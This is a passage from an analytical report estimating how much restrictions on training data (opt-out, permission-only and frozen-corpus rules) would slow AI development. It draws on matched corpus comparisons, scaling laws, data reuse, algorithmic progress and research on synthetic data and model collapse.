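| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 trillion | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 51.6 | 58.0 |

Comma's full average looks level with those of models trained on unlicensed text, but this overstates its success. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the matched test suggests that web filtering has improved a good deal since the earliest of them. Comma's code scores also raise its average, and without them it falls one to one and a half points behind most of those models.

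Programmers publish so much software under open licences that a permission-only rule would still leave developers with plenty of good code. If a campaigner most wants to delay programming ability, because AI that writes software speeds up AI research, the rule would be a poor way to do it.

#### A permissive corpus that nearly caught up

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) ran a broader matched comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained models of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on nine corpora, using the same recipe and up to 300 billion tokens. For the largest models on the three best corpora, they extended training to a trillion tokens. Of the three permissively licensed corpora, Common Corpus came last at every size. Comma did better but stayed behind the curated web corpora, and the gaps between most corpora widened as the models grew.

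The third corpus, MixtureVitae, started near the bottom and climbed. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built it from openly licensed text, government material and a large amount of model-written instruction and reasoning data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it for 300 billion tokens roughly matched one trained on FineWeb-Edu, and they conclude that a capable model no longer requires indiscriminate scraping.

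In Nezhurina and colleagues' test-by-test breakdown of the same result, almost all of the catching up happened on two of the eleven tests, both of which reward familiarity with question-and-answer formats. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 64 points to 59. That gap implies an *m* between about 3 and 12, while the overall average implies an *m* near 1. For the permission-only rule, the nine-test figure better measures the value of the missing web pages, because the synthetic exercises replace lost data and belong in a later step of the calculation. MixtureVitae also includes some government web pages on a fair-use argument, which the example rule would not accept.

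### Pirated books and the Books3 dispute

Books should be considered separately because so many of the lawsuits concern them. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) tested publishers' material in Norwegian. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse. Norwegian has far less text online than English, so there may be fewer republished copies to make up for a missing newspaper.

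Jia and Nagaraj (2025) make a much larger claim in *Cloze Encounters*, which tested commercial models instead of training new ones. They took 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3, a dataset of pirated full texts. For each book, they blanked out a name in short passages and asked GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models to supply it. Names in popular books are easier to guess for other reasons, so they isolated the effect of Books3 using differences in how fully it covers each publication year. Models did significantly better on the books in Books3, and the advantage was larger for less popular titles. The gain was about 21 to 23% for the GPT models and 7 to 9% for Claude, Gemini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The 8-billion-parameter Llama showed no detectable gain.

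The legal scholar Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to calling this "performance". Other researchers had already used the same task to detect which books a model had memorised. Filling in a name from a particular novel is very close to the next-token prediction that models are trained on in pretraining, so the score is unusually sensitive to whether the model saw that novel. Sag thinks a higher score is almost no evidence that the model is better at translating, summarising or following instructions.

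Sag is right about the compute multiplier. There is no known way to convert a 22% gain in guessing names from certain books into a change in general ability, so it would be wrong to enter it as a 22% loss of progress. But the study helps show where losses occur. The gain was larger for less popular books, presumably because fewer reviews and summaries of them exist elsewhere, which fits the republishing explanation. Recall of obscure material is also part of what users want from a model in law, history or medicine, even if it is a small part of what makes AI progress fast or dangerous.

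### What the small tests miss

The difference between the two Llama models suggests a weakness in nearly all of this evidence. The models in the matched pairs that test refusals or licences have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and may be too small to store rare facts even if their corpus contains them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their models were too weak for a reliable test of mathematical and scientific reasoning.

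Model size also affects which data are useful. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. With little compute, the filtered versions produced better models. But once models had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough, the complete sample produced better models than all five. They judged the models mainly by prediction error, but also ran some common benchmarks. They estimate that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could start to produce better models at around 10³⁰ calculations, far more than any training run has used so far.

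The Apple team found the same tendency at ordinary scales. The best results came from keeping the top 3% of the web corpus for a run of 10²⁰ calculations and the top 30% for a run of 10²³. A developer with more compute has to use more of the web, and so has less unused text of similar quality to replace whatever a law removes. A test that trains on 100 billion tokens out of several trillion, as Fan and colleagues' did, doesn't run into this shortage.

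Benchmarks can also hide losses. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, the models that Fan and colleagues trained scored 20.8 and 20.2, about what guessing would give. The test therefore can't detect missing knowledge in either model, but including it pulls the average gap towards zero. None of the matched pairs received reinforcement learning, so these comparisons don't show whether a gap after pretraining grows or shrinks once a developer trains the model to reason.

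The most serious problem is that experiments usually remove one kind of source at a time, while a strict law would remove many together. Suppose a fact appears on five unrelated pages. If a rule removes 8% of pages at random, the chance that it removes all five is 0.08⁵, or about 0.0003%. If it removes 95% of pages, the chance is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The loss rises slowly at first and then very steeply, so adding up the small effects of losing news, blogs and forums separately would badly underestimate the effect of losing them all. In practice, sites don't refuse at random. Large medical sites tend to refuse together, which is probably one reason medical knowledge declines before general knowledge does.

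### A range for the first two rules

For the opt-out rule, a defensible range for *m* is 1.0 to 1.3, with 1.1 as a middle value. The measured gap is consistent with values from 0.86 to 1.16, but removing decent pages is unlikely to help a developer, who could have dropped them voluntarily. The upper end allows for larger models that would have learned more from the missing pages, and for refusals since January 2025. The range assumes a developer who would otherwise have ignored every refusal, and the rule's effect is about half as large for one who already honours half of them. In medicine, the same exchange rate gives an *m* of roughly 1.5 to 3, though the rate comes from general benchmarks and may not suit medical ones.

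For the permission-only rule, *m* ranges from 2 to 10, with 4 as a middle value. The matched comparison between Comma and FineWeb supports the lower end. The upper end comes from the nine-test gap for MixtureVitae and from gaps widening as models grow. For programming, *m* could be close to 1. These figures apply to a developer who has not yet bought licences or generated new text.

The permission-only range also includes the effect of worse text but not the effect of having too little of it. After filtering, the Common Pile holds about 460 billion distinct tokens, so a developer with enough compute to train on 6 trillion would have to go through the whole dataset thirteen times. The extra loss depends on how much a model still learns from text it has already seen.

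## Estimate what reuse and better algorithms can replace

A developer that trains thirteen times on the Common Pile is using compute in place of text. How well that works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a producer can replace a scarce input with more of another.

Suppose a developer's output depends equally on data, *D*, and on everything else, *X*, and that both start at 1. The standard formula is

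output = (½ *D*^ρ + ½ *X*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

with ρ = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *D* × *X*. The table compares a rule that halves the data with one that removes 90% of them.

| Elasticity | Output after halving | Other inputs needed to restore it | Output after a 90% cut | Other inputs needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.75 | 1.5 times | 0.55 | 1.9 times |
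| 1 | 0.71 | 2 times | 0.32 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | No amount is enough | 0.18 | No amount is enough |

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the other inputs after the halving raises output from 0.67 to 0.80, and a tenfold increase raises it to 0.95, but it never gets back to 1. Just after the halving, however, output differs by at most 0.08 across the three cases, so comparing the scores of models trained with and without some data reveals little about the elasticity. To estimate it, researchers have to add other inputs and see whether the score recovers.

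Some models of AI progress assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, a company that lost half its research compute could keep its pace with about 1.8 times the labour. But the formula has no term for data, so it can't show whether labour or compute could replace data.

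### What extra compute buys when text runs short

Scaling laws, equations that predict a model's error from its size and training data, give a first estimate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* calculations. At the time, developers were training very large models on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with as much compute as an existing 280-billion-parameter model had needed. They used about 1.4 trillion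 tokens instead of 300 billion, and the smaller model was better.

In this equation, a larger model reduces only the second term, and reducing the third takes more tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants fitted the training runs badly, and instead estimated *A* = 482, α = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these exponents, the elasticity of substitution between parameters and tokens is about 0.74.

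The table applies these constants to the example developer from the earlier steps, who has enough compute to pretrain on 6 trillion tokens. It assumes a model with 300 billion parameters, so pretraining takes about 10²⁵ calculations. The figures are the avoidable loss, *L* − *E*, as compute grows.

| Compute | Text grows along with the model | Text stays at 6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.093 | 0.093 |
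| 10 times | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| 100 times | 0.041 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 times | 0.027 | 0.049 |

The lack of new text hardly matters for the first tenfold increase in compute. After the third, the developer has used 1,000 times as much compute but removed less than half of the avoidable loss, and without new text no model of any size could reduce that loss below 0.044.

If a rule cuts the same developer's training data from 6 trillion tokens to 2 trillion, the developer can match its old loss with a model about 5.4 times as large. That model trains on a third as many tokens, so it needs 5.4 ÷ 3, or 1.8, times the old compute, which makes *m* 1.8 for the shortage alone. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues first published, the same calculation gives an *m* of about 25. The equation is therefore much better for showing that a shortage gets worse with scale than for estimating how bad it is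 today.

With the newer constants, no model trained on fewer than about 780 billion tokens can match the original, however large it is. The Common Pile has 460 billion. But the equation assumes that the model trains on each token once, and a developer can train on the same text again.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this with models of up to 9 billion parameters and as many as 900 billion training tokens, some of which the models saw many times. Up to about four passes, repeated text was almost as good as new text. After that, each extra pass was worth less, and beyond about 40 passes it was worth almost nothing. They summarised the result in a formula for the number of new tokens that would be as useful as the repeated ones:

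equivalent tokens = *U* × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(*p* − 1)/15.4)))

*U* is the number of distinct tokens and *p* is the number of passes. Three passes over 2 trillion tokens are worth about 5.8 trillion new ones, so reuse would recover nearly all of the lost quantity in that example. Thirteen passes over the Common Pile are worth about 4.3 trillion, against the 6 trillion the developer would otherwise have used. When the scaling law uses these adjusted token counts, the way to match the old loss with the least compute is to make ten passes with a model about 1.8 times as large. The *m* for the shortage is then only about 1.4.

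Reuse makes up for less of the shortage as developers use more compute. Even endless passes over the Common Pile are equivalent to at most 7.5 trillion new tokens. A developer with ten times the compute would have trained on 19 trillion tokens without the rule, so the shortage gives an *m* of about 3.5. With 100 times the compute, practically no amount of extra compute makes up for the missing text. These figures extrapolate a formula from models of up to 9 billion parameters to models at least 30 times larger, so they could be well off. They also leave out a separate penalty that Muennighoff and colleagues found for making a model too large for its text, which would make the shortage worse.

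A permission-only rule would therefore slow developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones, if they had no other source of text. It would also affect the same developer more each year.

### Learning more from each token

Researchers have mostly tried to make training use less compute, since text was plentiful. A restriction would give developers a reason to save text instead, even if that took more compute, and the methods they found would add to what existing methods can replace.

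NanoGPT Slowrun, a public competition run by the company Q Labs, suggests that better algorithms and more compute can replace some training data. It fixes the training text at 100 million tokens but allows plenty of compute, from 15 minutes on one eight-chip server to no limit, depending on the track. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks. The winning approach was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of separately trained models. Ten models of 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on 100 million tokens, together did as well as a standard model normally does with a billion tokens.

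Multiplying this tenfold gain by the gain from repeated passes would be a mistake because the two may overlap. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula treats about 15 passes over a text as equivalent to one pass over ten times as much text. Slowrun's methods may partly recover that same gain in a setting where ordinary repetition fails because the models are so large for their data.

The ensemble also had 180 parameters for every distinct token. At the same ratio, the Common Pile would need an ensemble of about 83 trillion parameters. Developers probably wouldn't need to keep that ratio at larger scales, but nobody has shown how far they could depart from it. Running so many models for every user would also be expensive. Training a single model to imitate the ensemble could reduce that cost, and in a separate experiment, a model trained this way kept 83% of the advantage of an ensemble eight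 times its size. But the developer would still have to train the whole ensemble first.

Slowrun's entrants also repeatedly tune their methods against the same held-back test text, which can make a method look better than it is. The organisers have said they will change this text over time.

### Do better algorithms replace data?

People who argue that algorithms can replace data usually cite past improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, yet scores far higher on a broad test of exam questions. Researchers often call such gains "algorithmic progress", but as Epoch AI notes, the term usually includes better data. The gains therefore can't by themselves show that algorithms make up for lost data.

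The speed of this progress is one reason to doubt that algorithms explain most of it. The Epoch AI article's guess is that software improves about tenfold a year. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times more efficient. Their designs differ in several ways, but not obviously by enough to explain a millionfold gain.

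The article credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the strongest argument that better data fill the gap. Developers have gone from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do. They also buy a great deal of data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Millidge points to Alibaba's Qwen3, which is built and trained in almost the same way as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He argues from experience in the field, without detailed evidence, and suggests training old and new designs on both old and new data to see where the gains came from.

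#### An experiment that separates the two

In an experiment of this kind in 2026, a team chose a publicly documented training recipe and a public text corpus to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a set of web pages that a trained classifier selected as useful. The team scored every model on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests and calculated how much compute each combination needed to reach the same score.

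At 10¹⁹ calculations, replacing the oldest corpus with the newest gave the same gain as using 12.0 times the compute, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest gave the same gain as using 3.7 times. Measured in doublings of compute, newer data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The gains from better recipes and better corpora also barely depended on each other. A regression that added a fixed effect for the recipe to one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. If scores rise steadily with each doubling of compute, this is roughly what an elasticity of 1 would produce. A developer stuck with a worse corpus could then catch up by paying for better recipes or more chips. But this applies to the quality of text, and every model in the experiment was small enough to have plenty of it. The result therefore doesn't change the limit that the scaling law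 puts on a developer who runs out of text.

Evidence from images points to the same limit. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) divided improvements on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, into the effects of compute, data and algorithms. It found that better algorithms had contributed about as much as growing compute, mostly by reducing the compute needed for a given accuracy. They had done much less to reduce the data needed. For a developer short of text, such algorithms are equivalent to more chips, so their value falls along with that of extra compute in the last column of the scaling-law table.

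#### Why small experiments may undervalue algorithms

The 12.0 and 3.7 figures come from models trained with a millionth of the example developer's compute, and there are good reasons to think the balance changes at larger scales. Some algorithms help more as models grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in a very large one. A test on small models would find only the 1.1-fold gain.

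*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, measures how much more efficient the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is than the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending this trend to 10²³ calculations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but Epoch AI warns that this is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the study.

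The 2026 experiment left out the gains from the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important, the transformer and a better balance of model size and text. Its comparison starts in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, and it gave every recipe its best balance, even those from before Hoffmann and colleagues' discovery. The 3.7 is therefore probably too low as a measure of all algorithmic progress. But the omissions don't help the substitution reply much, because developers have already made both changes.

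The team thinks new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing the failures that stop training as models and clusters of chips grow. They also expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre pages as well as good ones. If so, the 12.0 figure is too high for leading developers.

If large models can use mediocre text, losing the best pages hurts them less. But they also need far more text in total, as the Apple team and Mohri and colleagues found when larger runs did better with looser filters. Larger models would therefore be hurt less by a rule that removed 8% of the web, but more by one that removed 95%.

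#### Kaplan's claim about algorithmic progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training.

This is good evidence that compute alone does not explain recent progress. It may not show that algorithms can replace data, because "algorithmic progress" probably includes better data. Kaplan was contrasting progress in methods with the total compute of a training run, and a two-way split of that kind counts better data as progress in methods. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of his article, describes pretraining loss as reflecting a company's data work as well as its model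 design and algorithms. It also reports his view that compute may still be the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. If a company generates synthetic text before a training run begins, a count of the run's own calculations may leave out the compute used to generate it, and any improvement from the text would then look like an algorithmic gain.

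His figures also show that much of the recent progress came after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison between the companies is rough because they measure loss on different text and used different settings for the index. Still, better pretraining text cannot explain either gap, so losing web pages would not directly have prevented these gains. The scaling law would not have predicted them either, since it predicts only pretraining loss.

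Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the company's loss figures. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows the loss falling much faster in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation. His explanation doesn't separate the effect of algorithms from that of data either.

#### When AI does the research

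Pachocki expects more from automation later. His company's models began producing major results in mathematics once their pretraining reached a certain quality, and he thinks a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Data work could speed up in the same way. An AI system can choose which pages to keep by training small models on different selections and comparing them. Greenblatt made this point about the 2026 experiment. So even if most past progress came from data, future progress from data need not depend on human effort.

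But automated research may not reduce the delay, because an unrestricted developer can automate its research too. If both developers become twice as efficient, the restricted one still needs *m* times as much compute as the other. The gap closes only if the new methods help a developer with little text more, as Slowrun's may, or if the restricted developer puts more effort into finding them. Better data selection may even widen the gap, because the unrestricted developer has far more pages to choose from.

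### Better use of old text and access to new text

Curation (selecting and cleaning text) is easy to confuse with access to new text, because both improve the data. The newest corpus in the 2026 experiment was much better than the oldest, but most of the corpora were selected from the same archive, Common Crawl. Much of the gain came from selecting better pages, which a developer may still do under most restrictions. The team notes that this uses up a finite stock. It adds no new text, and the selection can be improved only so many times.

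The three example rules affect these two kinds of improvement very differently.

Under the opt-out rule, the developer still has more than twice as much text as it can train on and can select from it as well as before, so reuse has little to replace. The estimate of *m* stays at 1.0 to 1.3, with a middle value of 1.1.

The permission-only rule allows curation but leaves much less data to curate. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the Common Pile, it has 46 billion tokens, and even unlimited passes over them would help only as much as about 750 billion new tokens. It would have to use most of the corpus, including the lower-quality text.

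The rule's two effects also compound. The earlier middle estimate of *m*, 4, accounts only for worse text. To compensate, the developer needs the equivalent of a training run four times larger, built from a fixed stock of text. Combining the scaling law with the reuse formula raises the middle estimate from 4 to about 8, the lower from 2 to about 3, and the upper from 10 to about 35.

New methods for learning from little text could lower these estimates. If they doubled the value of each remaining token, beyond what repeated passes achieve, the middle estimate would fall from 8 to about 5.5. No experiment at this scale supports that exact number, but a rich developer facing such a rule would have a strong incentive to look for these methods. For a permission-only rule, a reasonable range at this stage is 2 to 35, with 6 as the middle. The low end assumes that the methods eliminate the shortage.

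The frozen-corpus rule forbids curation as well as collection, so the developer loses the yearly improvement in the corpus, which was worth about 1.5 times the compute in the 2026 experiment. That gives an *m* of 1.5 after one year and 2.3 after two, in addition to any shortage once the old text runs out. Large models may gain less from better selection, which would lower these figures. Including synthetic text and material that companies pay experts to write, which the experiment left out, would raise them.

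The developer could move researchers from data work to algorithms, but if each kind of research has diminishing returns, the extra algorithmic progress will be smaller than the data progress it replaces.

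## Estimate what synthetic data can replace

Except under the frozen-corpus rule, a developer can use a model to write more text instead of only training repeatedly on the 460 billion tokens of the Common Pile. All synthetic text depends on human writing at some stage, and how much lost data it can replace depends on which stage that is.

### How developers make synthetic text

The usual method is to rewrite existing documents. A developer gives a model a web page, asks it to restate the page clearly or turn it into questions and answers, and trains on the result. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers report using or benefiting from this method. *Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation* (2025) expanded a corpus 3.9 times by rewriting each document several times for different genres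 and audiences. Rewriting can't reliably supply facts from a page that the developer no longer has.

A developer can also start from a topic. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters, with examples and exercises, around keywords from Common Crawl. Generating the chapters takes very little human text, but their facts come from what the model learned in its own training. Arithmetic depends less on human text, since a program can change the numbers in a problem and compute the new answer.

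The third method, distillation, trains a model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The new model needs only questions to put to the teacher, but the teacher had to be trained on all of its original data. Distillation therefore helps developers that are behind more than those already ahead. Under the permission-only rule, a developer could use its last model from before the rule as the teacher, but would find it harder to go beyond that model.

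Developers already produce synthetic text on a very large scale. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus contains two trillion rewritten tokens and that several recent models used hundreds of billions. The baseline should include all of this, as well as K2-Horizon's 10 trillion tokens.

### Synthetic and human text at equal token counts

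Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens, and judged them by how well they predicted human-written text. Rewritten web pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. But when the training budget was large, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The web text was unfiltered Common Crawl, so some of that gain probably comes from cleaning that large developers already do.

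Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the filtered web corpus DCLM. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. The model trained on DCLM alone averaged 13.77.

| Form of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
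| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding human text helped in every case. The best synthetic share was between 60% and 80%, whereas Kang and colleagues found about 30%. The difference may come from the tests. Many benchmarks measure how well a model handles questions and tables, which rewritten text is full of, while tests of predicting ordinary prose favor models trained on a lot of it.

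The gains were also uneven. Training on rewritten tables raised the score on a reading test by almost 19 points but lowered it on HellaSwag from 9.25 to 7.66. Synthetic text also trailed DCLM on PIQA. HellaSwag and PIQA are the two tests of everyday knowledge on which Comma, trained only on openly licensed text, fell well behind. Synthetic text is therefore weakest at replacing what the permission-only rule removes.

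The case for synthetic data is much stronger in mathematics. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the largely synthetic instruction, reasoning and maths material from MixtureVitae, the share of school maths problems their model solved fell from 47% to 3%. Removing the web pages lowered it only to 41%.

### Should a developer repeat a small corpus or rewrite it?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's team ran the 2026 experiment separating data from algorithms, but did not test synthetic data. Patel asked how much better it is to expand a small, high-quality corpus synthetically than to train on it several times.

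*BeyondWeb* compared models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens. Those that saw 10 billion tokens twice scored 45.5, and those that saw 20 billion different tokens scored 46.2. Models given a rewritten version of the same high-quality text for the second pass scored 49.2. DatologyAI, which published the paper, sells this kind of work. Two passes is also too few for repetition to do much harm.

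*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports a harder test. One 2-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on only 4 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of what a model that size would ideally have. It stopped improving after about thirteen passes, the number that the example developer would need with the Common Pile. A second model trained on the same text plus versions rewritten by generators that had learned through rewards to write well, stay faithful to the source and concentrate on what the model had not yet absorbed. A third model trained on as many tokens as the second, all different and written by people.

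| Test | Repeated text | Repeated and rewritten text | All different human text | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 124% |
| HellaSwag | 52.1 | 53.9 | 56.5 | 42% |
| PIQA | 70.1 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 30% |

On average, rewriting did better than having seventeen times as much human text. But it closed well under half of the gap on the two everyday tests, and none of the gap on PIQA with a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

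Knowledge leaking from the generator's own, much larger training corpus probably explains little of the gain. In the 400-million-parameter version, rewriting recovered 79% of the gap, but only 39% when Yu and Xiong dropped the reward for staying faithful to the source. If leaked facts had produced the gain, allowing more of them should have helped. The generator's earlier training may still have helped it choose good questions. The reward for useful text also relied on FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks, which may have pushed the generator towards benchmark-style questions.

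A comparison with a model that has plenty of human text but no synthetic text also understates the restricted developer's disadvantage, since its rivals use synthetic text too. Yu and Xiong tested the 400-million-parameter model with 0.4 billion and 1.2 billion tokens of human text. The larger corpus added 3.7 points with repetition alone and 4.0 points with rewriting, so rewriting helped both models but did not narrow the gap between them. However, both models were short of text, while the example developer's unrestricted rivals are not yet. The result applies better to later years, when they may be.

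#### An encyclopedia expanded a thousandfold

SYNTH, described in *It's All Training* (2026) by the French company Pleias and its academic partners, is the closest thing to a permission-only corpus built by rewriting. They used 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens, to generate nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and explanations in eight languages. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than an identical model trained on English Wikipedia repeated about seventeen times, although the Wikipedia model had received extra training in answering questions. In the other two tests, rewriting also beat repetition.

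SYNTH's advantage over good web text is less certain. When Niklaus and colleagues tested it on their own benchmarks, it scored 10.03 and DCLM scored 13.77.

Generating many synthetic versions of selected articles does not teach a model about subjects those articles don't cover. Asked about subjects from the selection, the largest SYNTH model declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its checkable claims were correct. For 600 other Wikipedia subjects, it declined 67% of the time and its accuracy fell to 62%. A web-trained model with the same number of active parameters declined only 7% of the time on those other subjects and was 81% accurate.

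Computing is a smaller obstacle. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 Nvidia H100 chip-hours, using a generator with 1.7 billion parameters. At that rate, expanding the Common Pile to 6 trillion tokens would take about 170,000 chip-hours, roughly 2% of the chip-hours needed for a pretraining run of 10²⁵ calculations. Larger generators would need more computing, but in their tests, increasing the generator's size beyond about 1 billion parameters helped little.

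### Model collapse

Many people doubt synthetic data because of model collapse, a decline in quality when models learn from the output of earlier models. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the 2024 experiments that made the idea famous, in which Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on human data, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Each generation lost some information about the original data.

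When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 kinds of fact and a model learns their frequencies from a finite sample. If one kind happens not to appear in the sample, the model never produces it and no later generation can learn it. Eventually only one kind remains. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) shows that, in such a model, the expected number of generations this takes is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, a measure of variety, of the starting distribution. For a sample of a million items, it takes millions of generations. On these assumptions, total collapse is almost no threat at present, though rare facts disappear much sooner.

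The main reply is that Shumailov and colleagues replaced the human data at each step, which no sensible developer would do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data, added each generation's output to it, and found that this avoided collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a simple statistical model collapses over successive generations when its real data is fully replaced, and that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

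Not everyone accepts the reply. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work finding that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and an argument that adding to the real data only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. It also notes a complaint that researchers use "collapse" for several different failures. That explains part of the disagreement, since a model that stops improving with more data is very different from one that produces nonsense.

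Kang and colleagues tested one generation of synthetic training at a more realistic scale and found no decline with rewritten pages. Mixtures containing textbooks written from keywords showed some of the predicted damage, especially with small training budgets. Kang and colleagues point out that the more pessimistic results come from simplified mathematical models and small language-model experiments. Their study does not show what happens over many generations.

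The opt-out rule leaves about 14 trillion tokens of human text, so it resembles the safe case of adding synthetic data to real data. The permission-only rule also resembles that case at first, but human text would make up only about 8% of a 6-trillion-token run, and about 2% after a tenfold increase in compute. The developer can avoid a long chain of generations by continuing to use a generator from before the rule. It can also add newly licensed text each year, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that regular additions of real data prevent collapse. Under the frozen-corpus rule, there is no new synthetic text to cause a collapse.

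### Data laundering

A generator that rewrites openly licensed pages may have been trained on millions of unlicensed ones. Critics call this data laundering, because one model trains on protected works and then produces apparently unowned text that is used to train the next.

When Nguyen and colleagues built MixtureVitae, they accepted synthetic text if both the source material and the generator had permissive licences, and placed it in the same low-risk category as public-domain text. But a permissive licence on a model covers only what its maker can license, and the maker can't give permission on behalf of the writers whose works the model learned from.

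Whether a ban on training with protected works covers this text depends on how the ban is worded. Copyright generally protects an author's expression but not the facts, so a newly written chapter on heart disease would not normally infringe the copyright in a medical textbook. A generator that reproduces protected passages can infringe, as the Munich case about song lyrics showed. The Munich ruling against Suno could have a wider effect, because if a model itself contains copies of protected works, an order to stop using those works might also prevent the developer from using the model as a generator. None of the rulings described so far decides whether a developer may train a second model on the first one's original output.

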